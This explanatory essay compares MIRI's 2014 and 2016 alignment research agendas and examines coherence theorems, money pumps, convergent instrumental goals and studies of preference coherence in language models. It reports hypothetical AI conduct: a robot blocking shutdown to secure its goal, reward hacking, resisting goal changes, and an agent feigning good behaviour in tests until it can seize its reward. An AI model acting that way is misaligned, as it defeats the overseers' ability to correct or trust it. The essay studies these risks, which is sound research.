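# MIRI's 2014 agent foundations agenda and its 2016 machine-learning agenda compared

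## The two agendas and the question each asked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its stated mission is to ensure that the world is better off when people build machines more intelligent than themselves. Its researchers published two plans for technical work toward that end. Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* came out in December 2014, accompanied by six supporting papers, one for each research topic. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor and Yudkowsky with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, followed in July 2016.

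MIRI renamed its first agenda when a second was on the way. On 15 July 2016 it added a note to *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the post that had announced the 2014 agenda, explaining that the new title would help readers tell the two apart. The revised text, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), became a chapter in a Springer anthology in 2017. It covers the same six topics as the original but is worded a little less confidently. The original opened with the claim that "barring catastrophe, it seems clear" that AI progress will one day produce agents at or above human level. The revision makes this conditional on progress continuing.

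### Agents, utility and learning

Taylor and colleagues use "agent" for a system that pursues a set of goals through a series of actions. They count a system as having goals if it optimizes an objective function, a rule that scores results. A chess program that searches for winning moves meets this definition, which doesn't require consciousness or humanlike motives.

A utility function is one kind of objective function. It assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent is to prefer. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, the standard theory weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

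$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes $o$, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest total.

In a talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor, lead author of the 2016 agenda, gave an example of why this worries people. She described a system whose goal is a sandwich in the room, with utility 1 for every outcome that has a sandwich and 0 for every other outcome. Walking over and making the sandwich might work 99.9% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.999. Part of the remaining 0.1% is the chance that a person shuts the robot off. A plan that also prevents such interventions might succeed 99.9999% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.999999. A maximizer takes that plan,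 even though the gain is less than 0.001 and the goal doesn't mention people.

A machine-learning system gets most of its behavior from data rather than from rules that programmers wrote, as a conventional program does. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that nobody can plausibly write a rule that picks out cats in images, but people can specify a system that learns to do it from examples. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and then receives a number called the reward. Training pushes it toward actions that bring more reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

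Taylor and colleagues distinguish reward, which is part of what the system perceives, from a utility function, which in their usage is about the world as the system models it. A system that tricks its own camera into registering a sandwich may collect the reward even though no sandwich exists.

The two agendas also use "aligned" a little differently. For Soares and Fallenstein, an aligned system is a smarter-than-human one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They add that "the interests of sentient beings" would be more careful wording than "human interests". Taylor and colleagues ask for behavior that fits the interests of the operators, the people who run the system. This is a narrower requirement, because a system could do a job the way its operators meant without having any goal that would be safe to pursue without limit.

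### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein organized their agenda around three questions: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to formally specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers fix the mistakes that early systems will certainly contain.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* deliberately left open when advanced AI would arrive and what it would look like. Soares and Fallenstein sought problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, and expected them to matter whether such systems came "in ten years or in one hundred years". MIRI explained the formal style on its web page for the paper. Little was known about how such systems would work, so the researchers concentrated on basic concepts likely to be useful across designs. Although Soares and Fallenstein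 assumed no particular design, they consistently described the system to be aligned as an agent with goals.

Each question gets a division of its own. Highly reliable agent design answers to the first, and it contains four topics.

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent itself. This covers naturalized induction (learning from inside the world one is learning about) and ontology identification (finding, inside a learned model of the world, the things that a goal refers to).
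- Decision theory: what makes an available action the best one, when the agent and its choice are themselves part of the environment.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had the time or means to work out.
- Vingean reflection: how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself, whose particular actions one therefore cannot predict. The name comes from the writer Vernor Vinge.

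The second division, error tolerance, aims to keep the designers' mistakes correctable. Its main topic is corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators. It also includes the narrower problem of utility indifference, which is how to specify a utility function that lets people switch the agent's preferences on demand without giving the agent an incentive to cause or prevent the switch. Another topic is domesticity, the problem of giving an agent an incentive to have a low impact on the world.

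Corrigibility therefore belongs to error tolerance, not to highly reliable agent design. In the agenda's sense, a reliable agent dependably pursues the goals it is given, which does not mean it can be switched off. If those goals are mistaken, this dependability makes the agent hard to correct.

The third division, value specification, covers how to give a system the intended goals. Its original title, "The Value Learning Problem", describes the contents better, since Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write out human intentions by hand and that a system would have to learn them. The topics are multi-level world-models (built from sense data in a form that can be used to specify goals), ambiguity identification (noticing what the training data leave unsettled), operator modeling (extracting preferences from a model of the operators) and normative uncertainty (what to do when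 unsure what one ought to do). They label the last a philosophical problem and the others technical ones.

Highly reliable agent design takes up about five of the revised agenda's eleven pages of text, and the other two divisions together take up fewer than three. Soares and Fallenstein explained that this division raised the most questions they could work on at the time. They argued separately that theory of this kind should come before working systems.

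### The 2016 agenda

The second agenda started from a narrower question. In its advance announcement of May 2016, MIRI asked what would follow if "techniques similar in character to present-day work in ML" (machine learning) created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason generally at least as well as a human. Recent progress in deep learning prompted the question, because it suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be both powerful and general.

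In her talk, Taylor listed three assumptions behind the work: future AI systems will probably look like more powerful versions of current machine-learning systems, AGI will probably arrive within a couple of decades, and building task-directed AGI is a good idea. She wasn't confident in all three, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the likeliest alternatives. She also gave reasons to do the work for people who doubted either of the first two. Someone who expects AGI to look quite different might still study the machine-learning aspects because they are easier to work on now, and someone who expects it to take much longer might still prioritize the short-timeline scenario because it is more urgent.

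The third assumption, which concerns task AI, has no such fallback. Task AI carries out limited tasks that people give it. MIRI contrasted it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls sovereign AI, which tries to optimize the world at large over the long term. Taylor's examples of tasks were building a million houses and curing cancer, so "limited" refers more to how concretely people can state the goal than to the size of the job. Her example of a goal that is not a task was learning human values and doing what humans would consider good on sufficient reflection. A task AI would also rely on a moderate amount of human help to clarify the goal and evaluate its plans, although the system would do most of the intellectual labor.

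MIRI hoped that task AI would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, after which people could build more ambitious systems under less time pressure. This plan depends on a system modest enough to be safe also being powerful enough to prevent those catastrophes. If it were too weak, the time pressure would remain.

Soares and Fallenstein had not chosen between the two kinds of system. They discuss domesticity, which would suit a task AI well. But in their discussion of normative uncertainty, they also consider a system that works out what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think, which is very close to Taylor's example of a non-task.

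Taylor and colleagues listed eight problems:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: training a system to notice, and report, that its training data do not settle how to classify a new case.
2. Robust human imitation: training a system to imitate people effectively at complex and difficult tasks.
3. Informed oversight: training a reinforcement learner to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance accurately.
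4. Generalizable environmental goals: giving a system goals about the state of the world instead of its own sensory data.
5. Conservative concepts: training a classifier to form useful concepts that leave out highly atypical examples and edge cases.
6. Impact measures: finding penalties that steer a system toward its goal with minimal side effects.
7. Mild optimization: designing systems that stop when they have achieved the goal pretty well, without hunting for the best possible score.
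8. Averting instrumental incentives: designing systems that lack the default reasons to deceive their operators or compete for resources.

The July 2016 announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, splits the list after the third item. The first three problems concern making the system safer by giving up some of its autonomy, and the other five are meant to help where human oversight isn't feasible. The split explains why two of the problems, ambiguity identification and conservative concepts, look so alike. Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge understocked and there is a cat in the kitchen. A robot with ambiguity identification recognizes that it is unclear whether cats are food and asks somebody, while one with conservative concepts treats cats as not food and carries on.

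The 2016 agenda takes its structure from the two shorter divisions of the 2014 one. Taylor and colleagues took the names "value specification" and "error tolerance" from Soares and Fallenstein and organized all eight problems around them. They described highly reliable agent design as a separate research program.

### How the topics line up

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came out between MIRI's May announcement and the agenda itself. It was written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from poorly designed machine-learning systems. They thought talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for discussing accidents productively and tended to make the discussion speculative. Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) likewise called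 it essential to ground such concerns in real machine-learning research.

Amodei and colleagues sorted five problems by where the design went wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the objective itself is wrong, the robot may knock over a vase because that is faster (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no messes (reward hacking). If the objective is right but impractical to check often, the robot has to learn from rare feedback to throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones (scalable oversight). Learning can still go wrong with a correct objective. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or use habits it learned in the office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

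MIRI charted how the topics in all three documents correspond and warned that some of the matches were very rough. The table below rearranges that chart, except for one entry that comes from Taylor and colleagues, who describe corrigibility as a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives.

| MIRI's heading | 2014 agenda | 2016 agenda | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | Realistic world-models | Generalizable environmental goals (related) | Reward hacking (related) |
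| High reliability | Decision theory | – | – |
| High reliability | Logical uncertainty | – | – |
| High reliability | Vingean reflection | – | – |
| Error tolerance | Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification (same problem) | Distributional shift (related) |
| Error tolerance | – | Robust human imitation | – |
| Error tolerance | – | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight (related) |
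| Error tolerance | – | Conservative concepts | – |
| Error tolerance | Domesticity | Impact measures (same problem) | Negative side effects (related) |
| Error tolerance | – | Mild optimization | – |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | Averting instrumental incentives (broader) | – |
| Error tolerance | – | – | Safe exploration |

Some of the problems listed as "related" have real differences. Scalable oversight is about human feedback that takes too much time or money to give often. Informed oversight, as Taylor and colleagues define it, is about supervising a system that is complex and may be deceptive, even if feedback is easy to get. They also wanted solutions to do more than work on present-day systems, and considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system lacks some discoverable fact or can't find a particular strategy.

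The most important difference is that three of the four topics in highly reliable agent design (decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection) have no counterpart in the 2016 agenda. The fourth, realistic world-models, carries over only in part. MIRI said its work on this topic under the 2014 agenda had mainly concerned naturalized induction, while the new work would lean toward ontology identification, because a goal about sandwiches is of little use to a system that cannot locate sandwiches in its own model of the world. MIRI had not given up on the other three topics, and it planned to keep spending about half its time on the older agenda.

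## Coherence theorems and what they imply about AI systems

Taylor's sandwich robot was given a utility function. Real machine-learning systems aren't, so her example doesn't explain why an advanced AI would act like an expected utility maximizer. The usual answer in AI safety is the coherence argument that an agent with conflicting preferences needlessly gives up things it wants, and that highly capable agents don't do this. The mathematics behind this argument is decades older than either MIRI agenda. Most of the dispute is about how much of the conclusion follows from the mathematics.

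### The axioms and the theorem

Decision theorists treat choices as choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with only one possible outcome. If $X$ and $Z$ are lotteries, then $pX+(1-p)Z$ is the lottery that yields $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. The notation $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ means that it strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$.

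John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, built their theorem on four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), states them as follows:

- Completeness: for all $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
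- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX+(1-p)Z \succ pY+(1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 make $pX+(1-p)Z \succ Y$ and $Y \succ qX+(1-q)Z$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $U$ such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,U(o)$$

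In words, the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. An observer can work out the utilities from the agent's choices. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any other outcome is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance $p$ of the best outcome and $1-p$ of the worst. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the agent's choices.

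The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's choices, not what goes on inside the agent. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his spending will look as though he put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant and has never thought of a number.

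Independence is the least obvious of the axioms, and people often break it. Yudkowsky describes a version of a famous experiment in which most subjects prefer a certain \$1 million to a 90% chance of \$5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of \$5 million to a 50% chance of \$1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first requires $U(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,U(5\text{M})$, while the second requires $0.45\,U(5\text{M}) > 0.5\,U(1\text{M})$, or equivalently $0.9\,U(5\text{M}) > U(1\text{M})$.

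### Money pumps

So far this shows only that some preferences fit the formula and some don't. A money pump is supposed to show what is wrong with the ones that don't. It is a series of trades, each of which the agent wants to make, that leaves the agent where it started but poorer.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at \$5,000, B an associate professorship at \$5,500 and C an assistant professorship at \$6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A, because \$1,000 is a lot of money. He holds A and pays the dean \$20 to exchange it for C. He then pays another \$20 to exchange C for B, and \$20 more to exchange B for A. He now has his original contract and \$60 less, and he still prefers C to A.

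He has followed a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy was better in at least one respect he cares about and worse in none. He could have kept A and the \$60. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she values oranges.

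The obvious reply is that the professor should have looked ahead. If he knows what the dean is going to offer, he can see that taking B will end with him paying to get back to A. He prefers C to that, so he stops at C. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this pump and gives another that it doesn't defeat. The professor again holds A, and now hears three offers in turn, each of which ends the negotiation if he accepts it:

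1. Keep A, but pay \$20.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

If he turns down all three offers, he keeps A for free. But reasoning backwards, he sees that he would accept the last offer, because he prefers C to A. If he turned down B, he would end up with C, so he would accept B, which he prefers to C. If he turned down the opening offer, he would therefore end up with B. As long as he prefers A to B by more than \$20, he pays \$20 for a contract he already had.

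### Dutch books

An expected utility maximizer needs probabilities as well as utilities. The counterpart of a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose the agent money whatever happens.

Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It will pay \$0.60 for a ticket worth \$1 on heads and \$0.70 for a ticket worth \$1 on tails, spending \$1.30 on a pair of tickets that pays exactly \$1. If its probabilities summed to less than 1, a bettor could profit by buying both tickets from it.

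The same method yields the rule for conditional probability, that the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of a late train, if it rains, at 0.7. The chance of both should be 0.42, but the agent puts it at 0.2. In Yudkowsky's example, which uses these numbers, the bettor sells the agent ten \$1 tickets on rain and ten on a late train given rain (with a refund if it stays dry), and buys ten tickets on both happening from the agent.

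| What happens | Rain tickets | Late-train tickets | Tickets on both | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | +\$6 | \$0 (refund) | –\$2 | \$4 |
| Rain, train on time | +\$6 – \$10 | +\$7 | –\$2 | \$1 |
| Rain, train late | +\$6 – \$10 | +\$7 – \$10 | –\$2 + \$10 | \$1 |

The setup is artificial, because hardly anyone offers to buy and sell bets at the same price. Yudkowsky grants this and treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer story about an agent that prefers more apples to fewer. They also concern only degrees of belief, as Thornley points out. An agent could have flawless probabilities and still go round in circles over contracts. (Logical coherence, which extends this kind of consistency to mathematical sentences, is a separate matter for a later section.)

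### The argument from coherence to AI risk

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied these ideas to machines. In a passage from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that Thornley quotes, he wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by the expectation of a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that cause it to lose resources without benefit. The full argument has four steps:

1. Preferences that don't fit expected utility theory are costly, because in some situations an agent that has them will follow a dominated strategy.
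2. Sufficiently capable systems won't have such preferences, because their developers, their training or the systems themselves will remove them.
3. Such systems will therefore act as expected utility maximizers.
4. Maximizing most utility functions involves gaining resources and resisting shutdown or changes to one's goals.

Yudkowsky described his demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs, that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and he acknowledged that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He concluded that even if a powerful AI wastes resources in some way too subtle for people to notice, people will still do best to think of it as having consistent preferences.

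### Whether incoherent preferences have to be costly

Thornley uses completeness to challenge the claim that preferences no utility function can represent lead to dominated strategies. An agent can lack a strict preference between two things because it is indifferent, as most people are between two pots of \$10. Adding a dollar to either pot settles the choice. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no strict preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

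Such an agent's preferences permit trades that lose it money, but don't require it to make them. If it starts with the egg and a dollar, it could trade both for the album and then trade the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. It could also decline either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that followed this policy would keep the album after the first trade. He proves that the policy protects against every money pump for completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. John Wentworth, a researcher who had written about incomplete preferences earlier, has a simpler policy, which is to trade only for something strictly better. This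 works less well, because the agent would refuse to trade the egg for the album even if it knew that it could then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar.

The gap also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Yudkowsky named the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald as the real argument behind his examples. That theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it doesn't fill the gap because, as Thornley notes, it applies only to agents whose preferences over actions in a given set of circumstances are already complete and transitive.

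Gustafsson thinks completeness can be defended. He relies on a principle called decision-tree separability, under which only the options still open affect what it is rational to choose now. If the agent is choosing between the album and the egg, it shouldn't matter that it once had an egg and a dollar. Thornley's policy violates this principle. But Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, and Thornley replies that the AI argument depends on a prediction that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. He sees no reason to expect this when a policy of remembering them has no disadvantage.

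The same move works for independence. Someone with the \$5 million preferences above starts with a switch set to a 50% chance of \$1 million and pays a penny to change it to a 45% chance of \$5 million. A coin flip then removes the half of the cases in which both gambles pay nothing. Now the choice is between a certain \$1 million and a 90% chance of \$5 million, so they pay another penny to change it back. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces this to a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that independence follows if agents both carry out the plans they make and consider, at each point, only what is still possible. An agent can keep the first condition and drop the second. It then sets the switch, leaves it alone after the coin flip, and loses at most one penny. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Gustafsson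 does not accept resolute choice as a way to escape money pumps.

There is no complete money pump against an agent that violates continuity. Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument, in which such an agent may pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of some outcome, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss.

A reader who commented on Thornley's post objected that nobody had made the strong claim he attacked, and asked him for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent outside expected utility theory is open to a dominated strategy in at least one situation. On that point his argument holds up. He has shown that incomplete preferences need not be costly, though not that training is likely to produce them together with the memory and the policy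 that make them safe. (He later proposed them as a route to AI that accepts shutdown, which belongs with corrigibility.)

### Whether capable systems would remove them

Even if a preference could expose an AI to losses, it may not be worth fixing, as the philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). The AI loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody operates it, and that person has to know the AI's preferences, control the goods in question and want to take advantage. Such a person could also use other methods. People exploit each other mostly through threats, lies and better information, and following expected utility theory protects against none of these.

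Removing the preference also has drawbacks. Acting exactly as an expected utility maximizer is computationally intractable for any agent with a detailed picture of the world, and effort put into coherence is unavailable for other tasks, such as understanding the stock market. Bales also considers an AI with circular preferences that designs its own successor. To break the circle, it has to leave out one of its preferences. If it leaves out the preference for C over A, the successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

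His example of successful incoherence is a company board choosing among three plans. Alice ranks them X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and a third member ranks them Z, X, Y. Majority votes then favor X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Companies make decisions this way despite facing fierce competition.

Bales concludes that pressure toward competence will make advanced AI approximate an expected utility maximizer more closely than it otherwise would, especially in common situations, but will not make it one.

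This is close to the position of the research group AI Impacts, which defends the argument. Its *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) claims that incoherent agents make choices that are worse by their own standards in at least some situations, though these situations may never arise. This supports a tendency toward coherence, whose strength depends on how often such situations arise.

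### Whether acting as a maximizer means anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the argument at a different point. Suppose an AI does act as an expected utility maximizer. He argued that this tells nobody what it will do, because any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Let $h^*$ be the complete history of what the system does and what follows, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

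A robot that only twitches maximizes this function when $h^*$ is a history of twitching. The professor who paid the dean \$60 also maximizes it if he wanted to hold A, then C, then B, then A again. AI Impacts gives the example of people who pay an airline to fly them somewhere and later pay to fly home, and nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped them.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to find a connection is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on which contract the professor ends up with and how much money he has, his trades are incoherent. Gustafsson's rule for this is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He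 considers it irrational to care whether one could have kept A for free, so under his rule that preference can't make the professor's trades coherent.

If utility can depend on whole histories, every system is trivially coherent, and a money pump does not prove a system incoherent. If utility can depend only on end results, coherence rules out a great deal, but someone must still show that advanced AI will care only about end results, and no coherence theorem does this. Bales likewise concludes that the argument is useful only with substantive assumptions about which utility functions an AI is likely to have.

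### Why a maximizer would want resources

The last step of the argument is simple if one grants a utility function over states of the world. Let $S$ be the set of plans an agent can carry out now and $S'$ the larger set it could carry out with more money or computing power. Because $S'$ contains every plan in $S$,

$$\max_{a \in S'} EU(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in S} EU(a)$$

More resources can't make an agent's best available plan worse, and they usually make it better. If the agent would gain more from having them than it would give up to get them, it has an instrumental incentive to get them, whatever its goal.

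Resistance to change follows in much the same way. An agent that wants sandwiches evaluates every plan by how many sandwiches result, including the plan of letting somebody reprogram it to make soup. The reprogrammed agent would be happy with soup, but the present agent makes the choice, and the plan scores badly by its standards.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled the argument that agents tend to seek resources mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). The agent in their model needs resources to act on the several regions of its universe. Even if its utility function ignores one region, the agent by default has an incentive to take resources from that region and use them in the regions it values.

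Shah's objection also applies here. Under the function $U(h)$ above, the twitching robot has no reason to want anything but twitching. An agent could also have a utility function over its own conduct, with a heavy penalty for seizing resources, and still be fully coherent. Whether a claim about "most utility functions" is true therefore depends on which class of utility functions is counted. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behavior. To conclude that coherent agents would be dangerous, one must also assume that they have goals about the world.

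### Preference coherence in language models

Developers don't write utility functions into large language models, so these models can be used to test whether coherent preferences appear anyway. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

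They then fitted a utility to every outcome $x$, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ to allow for inconsistent answers. Under this model the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap $d$ between their means and on the combined spread $s$ of the two utilities:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, which equals one half when the two means are the same and approaches 1 as the mean for $x$ rises further above the other. If the fitted numbers predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking explains most of what the model chooses.

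Larger models did better on every measure of coherence. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also had models compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. On questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

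The main result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

But accuracy of this kind measures only which option a model chooses more often, not by how much. Suppose a model picks X over Y 80% of the time, Y over Z 70% of the time and X over Z 55% of the time. The ranking X, Y, Z predicts all three majorities, so the model scores perfectly. Yet a condition called strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick X over Z at least 80% of the time, the higher of the other two rates. The condition holds whenever choices come from one ranking plus random noise of the same kind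 for every option. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations in every model and dataset tested, which no single ranking with noise of that kind could explain. As the title indicates, several rankings together predicted the choices better. This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues outright, because their formula gives each outcome its own variance and so permits some violations, but it does make "one utility function plus noise" a doubtful description of the models' preferences.

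Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, got a much more negative result from a different kind of question. They gave eight models trade-offs involving the AI itself, such as shutdown, deletion, loss of computing hardware or more oversight, and varied the stakes. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, 23 showed a statistically significant relation between the stakes and the choice. Only 5 counted as meaningfully coherent, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Mikaelson and colleagues take this as evidence against unified preferences. However, a model that always makes the same choice would also show no trade-off, and it isn't necessarily incoherent, since its switching point may lie outside the range they tested.

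None of these results settles Thornley's question about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reveal a preferential gap. They also average over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option comes out as indifferent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether a model makes a definite comparison when the options swap places. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a completeness index as the probability that the model answers with one of the offered options. To tell a gap from indifference, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes, as with the dollar and the Fabergé egg.

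Choices in a questionnaire may also have little to do with conduct. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted rankings of models' preferences to prepare for behavioral experiments, in which those preferences failed to act as incentives. Stated preferences give mixed evidence about instrumental incentives. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models' preference for power without coercion was moderate and didn't grow with scale, while most larger models were strongly averse to coercive power. This is weak reassurance, because a model that dislikes coercion as an outcome might still use it as a means. Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and larger models rated these lower the more deeply held the preference was. The argument about soup and sandwiches predicts this pattern, but Mazeika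 and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

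## Highly reliable agent design: the case for theory before systems

Questionnaires and behavioral experiments show how a model acts in the situations that researchers put it in. Soares and Fallenstein held that no amount of such evidence could justify trusting a smarter-than-human system by itself. They wanted a theory of reliable reasoning to come first, and the largest division of their agenda is a plan for finding one. Their argument has four premises:

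1. A smarter-than-human system may come up with plans that its designers never imagined, so good behavior in tests doesn't establish that it will behave well in use.
2. Since a failure could be catastrophic, the designers need justified confidence in the system. For this they have to understand formally which problem they want it to solve, and why this particular system will solve it.
3. Nobody can explain why a system works before there is a system, but researchers can already study the problem it has to solve.
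4. Ordinary AI research may not produce this understanding before somebody builds a dangerous system.

If all four are true, somebody should be working on the theory before there is anything to apply it to.

### An oscillator and a game of chess

To show that tests can mislead, Soares and Fallenstein described an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm repeatedly varied a set of candidate designs and kept the ones that scored best. Human designers normally rely on capacitors to make an oscillator, but one of the evolved circuits didn't use them. It used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

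In *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) asked what would have happened if Bird and Layzell had wanted a circuit that worked anywhere and had tested their method on a simulated board. They would have simulated the features they thought relevant, which wouldn't have included radio reception, so the tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

But a test of the real circuit in a room without computers would have exposed the flaw. The example shows that designers can leave something important out of a simulation, which more varied tests can partly remedy. Deception is a harder problem. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that can gain by seizing control of its own reward. If training punishes attempts to do this, the agent has a reason to placate its programmers until it is powerful enough to succeed. It then behaves well in every test, so more tests don't help. MIRI still called testing "essential,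 but not sufficient".

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain what a formal understanding would add. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess move does not.

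Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1950 how a machine could play perfectly. Let $v(s)$ be the value of a position $s$ for White, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and –1 for a loss. If the game is over at $s$, the rules determine $v(s)$. Otherwise

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

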